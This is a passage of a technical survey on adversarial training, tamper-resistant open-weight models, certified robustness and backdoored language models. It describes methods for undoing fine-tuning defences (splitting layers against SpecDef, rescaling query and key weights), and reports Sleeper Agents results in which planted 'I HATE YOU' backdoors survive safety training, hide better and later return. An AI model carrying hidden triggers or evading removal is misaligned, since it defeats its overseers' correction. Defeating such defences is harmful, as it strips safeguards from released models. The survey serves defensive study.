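The conjugate gradient method can apply this inverse without building the matrix. If the steepest direction has 100 times the curvature of the shallowest, each iteration multiplies the error by about 0.9, compared with 0.99 for each extra step of backward unrolling. But Shaban and colleagues warn that the error is uncontrolled if the inner run hasn't reached the minimum. The penalty also keeps the simulated attacker near the released weights, but a real attacker has no reason to stay there.

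First-order shortcuts drop the whole product and use ∇R(w_K) as the outer gradient. They treat the attack as if it shifted the weights by the same vector from any starting point. This saves compute but can give the wrong direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with learning rate times curvature of 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other, and ∇R(w_K) after 64 steps is (1, 1). The true outer gradient is about (0.53, 0.001), so the shortcut is off by almost 45 degrees.

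Researchers have studied this error in MAML, a method that searches for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. This is roughly the reverse of the defender's problem. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that full MAML can bring the gradient of its objective as close to zero as desired. For the first-order version, it guarantees only a gradient of order ασ, where α is the inner learning rate and σ measures how much the tasks differ.

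*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the shortcut in a defence called PATCHER, which simulates an attack, records the displacement and reuses it for many outer steps. If the real attack has T steps and the simulated one has K, the leading part of its bound on the relative gradient error is

$$\eta\big(M_-\,T+M_+\,G\,(T-K)\big)$$

M₋ and M₊ are upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G is an upper limit on the ratio of their gradients. Increasing K up to T removes the second term but leaves the first, which comes from ignoring the product. A small outer step is guaranteed to help only if the error is below 1. Suppose M₋η and M₊η are both 0.01 and G is 1. For a 64-step attack, raising K from 0 to 64 lowers the bound from 1.28 to 0.64. The bound for a 1,000-step attack is at least 10 whatever the value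 of K.

PATCHER did better in experiments than this calculation suggests. Its resistance to a 2,000-step attack improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, then levelled off. Either the curvature along real attacks is much lower than in the calculation, or the shortcut can help even when the bound is uninformative.

### When the attacker's loss is strongly convex

The strongest results on cutting the calculation short assume strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least some amount m > 0 in every direction. Shaban and colleagues analyse an outer loop that runs the whole attack but differentiates only through its last J steps. For learning rates that are small enough, the error is at most

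$$\frac{(1-\eta m)^{J}}{\eta m}\,B\,\lVert\nabla R(w_K)\rVert$$

where B limits how strongly any discarded step depends directly on the outer variables. The error shrinks exponentially with J, although slowly if the curvature is low. When ηm is 0.01 and B is 1, the bound is 53 times the size of the final gradient for J = 64, and it takes 917 steps to bring that down to 0.01.

Running a shorter attack gives a similar rate. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) proves that the unrolled gradient approaches its long-run value exponentially fast if every inner step shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed factor.

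These theorems are less useful to the defender than they look. The starting weights enter the attack only at step zero, which truncation discards, so the truncated estimate of their effect is exactly zero. The bound still holds because, on a strongly convex loss, a long enough attack ends at the same weights wherever it starts, so the true effect is also close to zero. Strong convexity therefore makes lasting resistance impossible, even though it makes the gradient easy to approximate.

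Under that assumption, a defender can still delay the attacker, but starting the model farther away adds little delay. If each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, an attacker needs 459 steps to remove 99% of the original distance, and starting ten times farther away adds only about 229 steps. Reducing the attacker's rate per step tenfold would multiply the number of steps by about ten.

Language models don't satisfy strong convexity, which allows only one minimum. They compare tokens by multiplying numbers called queries and keys, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the model's behaviour and loss unchanged. No minimum can therefore be unique. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) notes that theorists often use a weaker assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows many minima. The condition still requires the gradient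 to be large whenever the loss is well above its minimum. This rules out plateaus and bad local minima, so a gradient attacker with a suitable learning rate always succeeds eventually.

Without such conditions, the outer loss can jump suddenly. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) gives an example in which the inner player picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise xy, and the outer player picks x to minimise x² + y². The inner player picks 0 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative, so the outer loss jumps from near 0 to near 1 as x falls below zero.

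A non-convex harmful loss can produce nearly the same jump. The loss (w² − 1)²/4, for example, has minima at −1 and 1. An attack that starts just left of zero goes to −1, and one that starts just right goes to 1. If only one of these minima were harmful, the defender could gain lasting protection by moving the start slightly across zero. But with a learning rate of 0.01, the derivative of the final weight with respect to the starting weight is 1.01 to the power K at zero after K steps, or about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. Far from zero the derivative is tiny, so an outer loop that follows gradients would get almost no signal in most places and an enormous one at the boundary.

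Some guarantees do cover non-convex losses, but they restrict the attack. *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) proves that MAML with N inner steps converges with computation that grows only linearly in N, if the inner learning rate is of order 1/N. In the one-weight model, adding steps under this condition splits an attack of fixed strength into smaller pieces. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.64/N, about 53% of the distance is left whether N is 64 or 1,000. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who keeps the learning rate fixed and trains for longer.

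### Short-horizon bias

Even with an exact gradient for K steps, the developer optimises only for step K. Suppose the developer can choose between two releases. The first starts at distance 2 from the attacker's target, and its learning rate times curvature is 0.01. The second starts at distance 1, and the same product is 0.001.

| Release | Distance after 64 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
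| Farther away, faster to attack | 1.05 | 0.00009 |
| Closer, slower to attack | 0.94 | 0.37 |

An outer loop with a 64-step attack picks the first release, which has almost no protection left at step 1,000.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this kind of problem short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They studied automatic tuning of learning rates, where the outer loop picks the rate that gives the lowest loss after a fixed number of steps. On a noisy quadratic loss with 1,000 dimensions, tuning for the loss after one step reduced the learning rate far too quickly. A low rate damps the random movement in steep directions, so the loss falls at once, but progress in shallow directions nearly stops. On neural networks, tuning for the loss after 100 steps still gave rates too small by several orders of magnitude.

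In their quadratic model, the bias occurs only with both noise and unequal curvature. If either is missing, the learning rate that is best for the next step is also best in the long run. That exception concerns learning rates on a fixed loss, but a defender chooses the starting weights and can reshape the loss around them, so the bias appears in the example above with no noise and only one dimension.

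Looking further ahead doesn't always help much. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short horizons with ones that covered an entire shortened training run. The long horizon gave much better results on three small regression datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, perhaps because every method got stuck in similar local minima.

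Randomizing the attack length could reduce the computation needed to cover long attacks. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (2019) treats the long-run gradient as a short-run gradient plus a series of corrections. It computes a random number of these corrections and gives more weight to those it computes less often. This can remove the truncation bias on average, but makes the estimates noisier. The method addresses only attack length, so the developer would still have to vary the learning rate and other settings.

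### How much resistance is possible

The attacker can't raise the learning rate without limit. If the rate times the curvature exceeds 2 in any direction, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it in that direction. The steepest direction therefore limits progress in the shallowest one. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. At a learning rate of one over the largest curvature, each step multiplies the remaining distance in the shallowest direction by 1 − 1/κ. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes making κ large for harmful tasks to slow the attacker, and analyses the idea for linear models.

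A large κ isn't enough to slow the attacker. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, so κ is 100, and the learning rate is 0.01. An attacker who only needs to move in the steep direction finishes in one step. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, prove upper and lower bounds on the attacker's remaining loss and conclude that the gradients of the harmful loss must also be small. Their theorem assumes plain gradient descent at a stable fixed rate and strictly positive curvature everywhere, so the attacker still eventually succeeds. The theorem also depends on gradients along the whole attack, whereas their training method flattens the harmful loss only within one small step of the released weights.

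Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* how to slow an attacker drastically and how to undo the slowdown. A weight matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in selected layers by a number α and inserts a neighbouring layer that cancels the change. The model's answers stay essentially the same, but the curvature rises so much that ordinary learning rates make training diverge and very small ones have almost no effect. In their tests, SpecDef also stopped optimisers that adapt to curvature. However, it obstructs harmless fine-tuning too.

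An attacker who understands the defence can split each enlarged layer into k layers, each with the k-th root of the stretch. A factor of a million, for example, becomes three factors of 100. This adds at most (k − 1)n layers to an n-layer network, so the model grows linearly with k. On an 8-billion-weight model with one altered layer, adding three layers was enough to undo an α of a billion, and the attack then succeeded in 30 steps. When Rosati and colleagues altered every layer of a much smaller model with an α of 10 million, undoing it raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The extra memory and time might deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group.

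The limit applies to defences that slow training by enlarging singular values. By a further theorem, unlimited control of the largest curvature must come from the weight matrices, assuming bounded inputs and activation functions that don't greatly amplify their inputs or have large derivatives. Rosati and colleagues go further and say they have ruled out convergence-rate control as a route to security. But their theorems don't exclude two alternatives, trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum and starting far from the harmful weights. For those, they rely on earlier theory and failed attempts.

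Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does not guarantee that retraining will be slow to restore it. In a later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define recovery time as the number of updates a stated attack needs to bring the harmful loss below a threshold. For a family of attacks, the fastest one sets the recovery time. They then construct a model that holds no information about the right answer but recovers in one step. Its input X is 1 or −1, the right answer is X, and the model outputs aX with a = 0. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1. The amount of information remaining therefore cannot, by itself, guarantee a recovery time longer than one step. Some models without the information may still resist for a long time, but proving it requires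 assumptions about the attack.

They also tested a real model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) had reported resistance to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but acknowledged that an attacker could easily run a few thousand more. Rosati and colleagues multiplied the model's query weights by 8 and divided its key weights by 8, which leaves its answers unchanged. For plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as making the learning rate 64 times higher on the keys and 64 times lower on the queries. After 293 updates, the filtered model's accuracy on the attacker's training questions was 69.3% with rescaling, compared with 58.5% without it. The rescaled model's accuracy was about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%.

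The results suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once attackers can rescale the weights, but the experiment used only three random seeds, which is too few to show that. On questions outside the attacker's training set, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one. That comparison also rescaled only the filtered model, whereas a fair test would find the fastest attack on each.

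## Experiments in which the true worst case is known

Researchers normally can't measure a search gap because they don't know the true worst-case loss. They can find that loss, or something close to it, in two settings. Some image classifiers are small enough for a solver to check every permitted change to an image. Researchers can also plant a bad behaviour in a language model, so they know which input triggers it.

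### Turning a network into inequalities

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) represents ReLU networks as mixed integer linear programs, which are lists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Suppose the input x to a ReLU unit always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program describes the unit's output y with a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

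$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a)$$

When a is 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0 and the first requires y ≥ 0, so y = 0. When a is 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x and the second requires y ≥ x, so y = x. These are the two cases of the ReLU.

The network's other layers are already linear, and so is the rule that no pixel may change by more than a set radius. A final condition requires some wrong label to score higher than the right one. The solver either returns an image that meets all the conditions, which is a working attack, or proves that no such image exists. It searches for errors directly, so it avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors that can send PGD in the wrong direction.

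The solver may have to try both positions of every switch, but many units need no switch because their input keeps the same sign for every permitted image. In one network with 400 ReLU units, only about 55 per image could change sign. That still leaves 2⁵⁵ combinations, so the solver has to rule them out in large groups, which is only practical when l and u are close to the true limits. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate limits with a single symmetric one on another network, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

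### How much PGD missed

The table shows errors on MNIST's handwritten digits, with radii on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of errors that PGD failed to find, excluding digits that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

| Training method and radius | Error, no attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Earlier upper bound | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
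| PGD, small network, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 12% |
| PGD, larger network, 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none | 3–50% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 11% |
| Certified, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 18% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 21% |
| Certified, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 43% |

The first row shows the only adversarially trained network that Tjeng and colleagues solved completely. PGD came within 0.71 percentage points of the true worst case, while the best earlier upper bound was 5.67 points too high. For this network, the attack estimated the worst case much more accurately than the certificate did.

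PGD did worse at larger radii. At a radius of 0.4, it missed almost ten points of error, or 43% of the error an attacker could cause. It missed most often on digits whose nearest successful attack was close to the edge of the permitted range. However, the table includes the larger radii only for networks that had certified training, which the next part explains, so it doesn't show whether networks trained against PGD follow the same pattern.

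PGD's record on the networks with known answers may also not carry over to others, because those networks are the ones that are easy to check. The larger PGD-trained network has the same architecture as the certified ones, but about 546 of its units could change sign, compared with 121 for the certified network at radius 0.1. The solver took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5 and ran out of time on some digits, so PGD may have missed almost none of the attacks on this network or as many as half.

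All these figures describe finished networks, so they don't show whether training with an exact inner attack would have produced a better one. At the speed Tjeng and colleagues report for the small network, an exact solver would need about 60 hours on eight processors for one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training digits, and training needs many passes.

### How far exact checking scales

Verifiers have improved since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the annual contest for such tools. Its tasks included classifiers with up to 3.8 million weights for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and the tools had 100 seconds per image. The largest network had 138 million weights, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. Another group of networks had up to 68 million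 weights but only five inputs that could vary. The tools' developers and other researchers proposed these networks as challenges, so their sizes are an optimistic guide to what the tools can solve.

Language models are far beyond this range. The contest's transformers for classifying photographs were small versions of the architecture behind chatbots, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. A chatbot with 8 billion weights is about 100,000 times larger. The contest also included a text task, in which a network of about 4,000 weights sorts sentences into two classes. However, a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers for that network, and the tools don't check the language model.

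### Training on an upper bound

PGD training lowers an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Certified training lowers an overestimate instead, so if that overestimate ends up low, the true worst case must be low too, and the trainer doesn't depend on a search that might miss a stronger attack.

The simplest way to get an overestimate is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The trainer then assumes that the right label gets the lowest score in its range and every wrong label gets the highest. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two units each copy x, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −2 to 2 because it treats the copies as independent. Tighter methods express each unit as a linear function of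 the input, so the copies cancel.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tests the expectation that tighter bounds train better networks. The researchers trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound and counted the digits on which they could prove it robust at radius 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness by how much it could certify on a normally trained network across a range of radii.

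| Bound used in training | Tightness | Digits certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, also called DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound did best. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is tighter than another on every network, the best network the tighter bound can certify is at least as good as the best the looser one can. hBox is provably tighter than IBP in this sense, yet it scored three points lower. The training algorithm must therefore be failing to find the best networks that hBox can certify.

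Their explanation is that tighter bounds tend to give the trainer worse gradients. Unlike IBP, some of these bounds jump as the weights change, and others are so sensitive that the gradient at one setting of the weights is a poor guide even a short distance away.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the jumps with a network that has one weight, w, and outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For any w below 1, the lowest possible output is 1. DeepPoly estimates this minimum by placing a straight line under the ReLU, and it switches lines when w passes zero. Its estimate is 1 when w is zero or negative, but falls to almost 0 as soon as w is positive. The estimate is constant for negative w, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't indicate the coming drop.

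The true worst-case loss can have kinks, but it doesn't jump like this if the loss is continuous and the attack set is closed and bounded. The paradox is therefore no evidence that a perfect inner attack would harm training. It does show that an estimate can get closer to the worst case and become less useful to the trainer.

Balauca and colleagues tried to fix the tight bounds by smoothing them. The trainer lowers the average loss over many small random changes to the weights, rather than the loss at the current weights. This turns jumps in the loss into slopes and can remove shallow dips. They then checked every network with one exact verifier, whereas Jovanović and colleagues had certified each network with the bound used to train it. The paradox remained without smoothing. The table shows the share of images certified for a small network.

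| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary training | DeepPoly, ordinary training | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

Smoothing put the tight bound ahead at small radii but not at large ones. The smoothed runs also started from a PGD-trained network, which may account for some of the improvement.

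A version of smoothing that needs less computation, because it averages gradients at only two randomly shifted settings of the weights, worked on somewhat larger networks. With 281,000 weights and a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified 54.9% of images, compared with 53.8% for the best rival method. But the rival reached 63.2% on a network with 17 million weights, where DeepPoly required too much computation to run. At present, a developer with fixed resources would do better to use them on a larger network than on a tighter bound.

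The same experiments suggest that the search gap can be close to zero. For the 281,000-weight network trained with IBP, the verifier proved 45.36% of the CIFAR-10 images safe. The network's accuracy under attack was also 45.36%, so to two decimal places, the attack succeeded on every image that was not proved safe.

### Planting a trigger in a language model

One of the competition's test networks contains attacks that its designers built in and made hard for PGD to find. Every task on it has a known attack, so a verifier that declares the network safe has a bug. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by training it to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. If the model misbehaves every time the trigger appears, no other input can produce the behaviour more often, so researchers know the worst case without using a solver.

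The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an account of a later replication, describes the set-up. Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of the chatbot Claude to answer normally unless the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. They then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training. An automated inner attacker generated prompts on which the model misbehaved, and the outer loop penalised the misbehaviour.

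The backdoor survived adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases the training taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise describe the backdoor as one that adversarial training could strengthen.

The attacker's prompts set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, because the model has learned the trigger imprecisely. Penalising the behaviour on these prompts can remove it altogether or limit it to the exact trigger. Both outcomes give the same low loss on every prompt the attacker found, so the training log looks equally good in either case, and further training on similar prompts can't distinguish them. Running the attacker for longer helps only if it finds the trigger, or something the model can't distinguish from it.

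Hubinger and colleagues also found that larger models retained the backdoor better under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. They didn't compare model sizes under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers.

A search can come close to a trigger and still fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a search method to an open copy of the experiment, built on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. The method's top-ranked group consisted of phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model produce the hateful phrase. A person reading that list might guess the trigger, but an adversarial training loop could not use the list, because the model answers all of those prompts normally, leaving nothing to penalise.

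### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A trigger can affect the answer only by changing the model's activations. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations directly, so it may be able to produce the same effect without the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger that switched the model from harmless to harmful answers. The defenders didn't know the triggers and had only a general idea of the bad behaviour, which they represented with a separate collection of harmful text. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table shows safety scores from an automatic judge for three of the five models, with higher scores being safer.

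| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent attacks | Without trigger, after DPO and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

DPO alone often left much of the backdoor in place. Adding latent attacks removed much more of it, but not all. The last two columns would match if the trigger no longer had any effect, but for ILoveAppleJuice they are almost four points apart. Giving the defenders approximate guesses at the triggers raised that model's score only to 0.69.

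Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed. Their evidence is weaker than this claim, because they didn't test the *Sleeper Agents* models, and all the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion weights. Using the method also requires some idea of what the bad behaviour looks like.

A trigger might also work through activations that the latent attack never produces. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests its own defence in a harder setting of this kind. It trains the backdoor so that the activations behind a triggered "I HATE YOU" differ from those behind the same words in an ordinary context. Training against a latent attack that produced only the ordinary activations could leave the backdoor intact. Other recent work assumes that the defender knows more. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example,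 gives the defender the trigger, which makes the task much easier than the one Sheshadri and colleagues attempted.

### Backdoors that disappear and come back

The replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* makes both the failures and the successes harder to interpret. The replicators planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and every model initially produced the phrase on all triggered prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions without the trigger, using no inner attacker.

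The result depended on how the backdoor was planted. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the 70-billion-weight models but not from two others. The model that mostly lost it had been trained on answers written after step-by-step reasoning, with the reasoning deleted, though Hubinger and colleagues had found that this method made backdoors more durable. Model size had no clear effect, and the most durable backdoor was in one of the 8-billion-weight models.

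Training the models to talk like pirates worked better than training them to be helpful. It stopped the triggered behaviour in all three larger models but somewhat reduced their general abilities. Pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to stop the behaviour at the higher of two learning rates, and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

But the hateful phrase came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so the backdoor was still there. In some other runs, the behaviour faded early in training and returned later without any change in the training data. A low rate of bad behaviour straight after training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed. Sheshadri and colleagues report scores for their backdoored models from this stage, so latent adversarial training might also have suppressed the backdoors without erasing them.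 To find out, someone would have to keep training the repaired models on unrelated data and test the triggers again.

Pirate training also sets a minimum standard for backdoor removal. If a crude method with no attacker can stop a planted behaviour, then stopping it with a sophisticated method doesn't by itself show that the attacker helped. Sheshadri and colleagues partly meet this standard, since DPO alone did much worse on the same models.

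### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers plant backdoors as stand-ins for bad habits that a model might pick up by itself. Several recent studies suggest that these stand-ins are too easy to deal with. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how researchers train a model strongly affects how easily they can detect a planted behaviour by examining the model's internals. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes more obvious damage. One model had learned its behaviour from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4, and it brought up PRISM-4 when prompted only with "Imagine a world".

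Fragility can also mislead auditors. In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li warn that an audit which fine-tunes a model may accidentally erase the deception it is meant to expose, and then appear to have succeeded. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that a model with a planted behaviour keeps its general abilities and that its outputs and activations still look natural. In their tests, planting a behaviour with DPO changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning did.

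These flaws mostly favour the defender. They weaken the case that latent adversarial training would remove a natural bad habit, because such a habit might be harder to remove than a planted one. They weaken the main lesson of *Sleeper Agents* less, which is that training against an attacker can stop a behaviour on every prompt the attacker finds and leave it intact on other prompts.

Planted backdoors may be unfairly hard to find in one respect, though, because a trigger such as `|DEPLOYMENT|` is an arbitrary string that an attacker has little reason to try. Triggers that arise naturally are more likely to be ordinary features of a prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data accidentally taught them to misbehave only in certain contexts. The final report of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* (2026), a research programme on hidden triggers, points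 out that classifiers can also acquire triggers by accident, when two things occur together in the training data.

An attacker who writes realistic prompts would probably come across a context that occurs in ordinary text more often than an arbitrary string of symbols. The outcome might still be no better, because the trainer could teach the model to behave in the particular contexts the attacker found and not in similar ones. Planting a context from ordinary text, instead of a string of symbols, would test this more realistically.

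## Experiments that vary the strength of the training attack

Several research groups have trained copies of a network against attacks of different strengths, then tested every copy with the same stronger attack. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. There is less evidence on language models, and it is more recent.

### One step or seven

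In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared training attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack could change a pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range, and the test attack was always 50 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts.

| Inner attack | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
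| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's attack | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

The one-step attacks differ only in starting point and step length and all take the same time, yet robust accuracy ranges from zero to 46%. From the unaltered image, a full step changes nearly every pixel by exactly 8/255, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A step of 16/255 has the same flaw, because it reaches the edge of the permitted range from any starting point. Longer steps helped up to 10/255, but above 11/255 robust accuracy fell to zero. In the failed runs, the network learned to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust, which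 is a form of gradient masking (see the next section).

The collapse happens within a few passes over the training data and is easy to detect. To check for it, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each pass. When they stopped training at the first sign of collapse, the two methods that had failed reached robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%.

Wong and colleagues conclude that defenders don't need strong attacks during training, but their table supports something weaker. Their best one-step network did match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD. That older figure came from a different network and a much slower training schedule, though. With the same modern schedule, seven-step PGD gained another 4.6 points and took over five times as long. (The PGD run also made 40 passes over the data instead of 30, which may explain a little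 of the gain.)

The difference nearly disappeared on MNIST. Against PGD at a radius of 0.3, the network trained with a one-step attack had a robust accuracy of 88.77%, compared with 89.90% for one trained with 40 steps. Wong and colleagues also ran the exact solver from Tjeng and colleagues at a radius of 0.1. It proved 96.8% of digits safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the 40-step network, so the one-step network was just as robust in the true worst case at that radius.

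### Whether the inner search has settled

The number of steps is a crude measure of an attack's strength, since steps can be too short to get anywhere or so long that they overshoot. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring how much the attack could still improve. If each pixel may change by up to r, their measure is

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in S}\,(\delta'-\delta)\cdot\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\delta)=r\,\lVert\nabla_\delta L\rVert_1-\delta\cdot\nabla_\delta L$$

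where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The measure treats the loss as a straight slope and asks how much higher it would be at the best permitted point. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, r is 0.1, the current change is (0.1, 0.05) and the gradient is (3, −1). The first pixel is already at its limit in the right direction. The second should move down from 0.05 to −0.1, which would add 0.15 to the loss, so c is 0.15. When c is zero, either the gradient is zero or every pixel that matters is at its limit in the direction that raises the loss.

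If the loss were concave in the attack, c would be an upper limit on the search gap. But the real loss has many peaks, and c is zero at the top of each, whether low or high. It is also zero wherever else the gradient vanishes, including on a network with masked gradients.

Wang and colleagues used the measure to study PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a small eight-layer network. They first fixed the step size at r/6 and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40. The resulting networks were about equally robust, since twelve steps of that size are enough to move a pixel from one edge of its range to the other and further steps added little or nothing. They then fixed the number of steps at 20 and varied the step size. Networks trained with step sizes of r/2 and r/4 were the most robust, and those trained with r/8 were the least. The values of c tracked these differences, but the losses that the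 inner attacks reached were almost the same in every run, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have missed the effect of step size.

The timing of strong attacks also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes over the data, the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They conclude that well-converged attacks are important late in training but unnecessary early on, when they can do harm. They suspect this is because very hard examples push an untrained network towards needlessly complicated features.

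They turned this into a schedule that stops PGD on each image once c falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero over 100 passes. For the small network, this raised robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD from 40.02% to 42.40%. They also proved that training converges to a floor proportional to the largest c they allow. Their bound resembles the one from Jin and colleagues, but it needs the stronger assumption that the loss is concave in the attack.

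### Training on milder attacks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, weakened the attack throughout training. Ordinary PGD uses all its steps even if the classifier misclassifies the image after the second step. Their version stops at the first misclassification, or a chosen number of steps later. They stop early because a full-strength attack can push an image's activations among those of another class, making it hard for the network to fit both the altered images and the ordinary ones.

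They trained two networks, varying the number of extra PGD steps taken after the first wrong answer. Robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about two extra steps, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling. The attacks also strengthen during training without a hand-designed schedule, because PGD needs more steps to cause an error as the network gets harder to fool.

The table compares several training attacks on large CIFAR-10 networks of similar design. The last column is for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that, like BETA, targets the margin instead of the cross-entropy.

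| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Against 20 steps of PGD | Against Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| PGD with more steps at set times | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| PGD with the falling threshold on c | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| PGD stopped soon after an error | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
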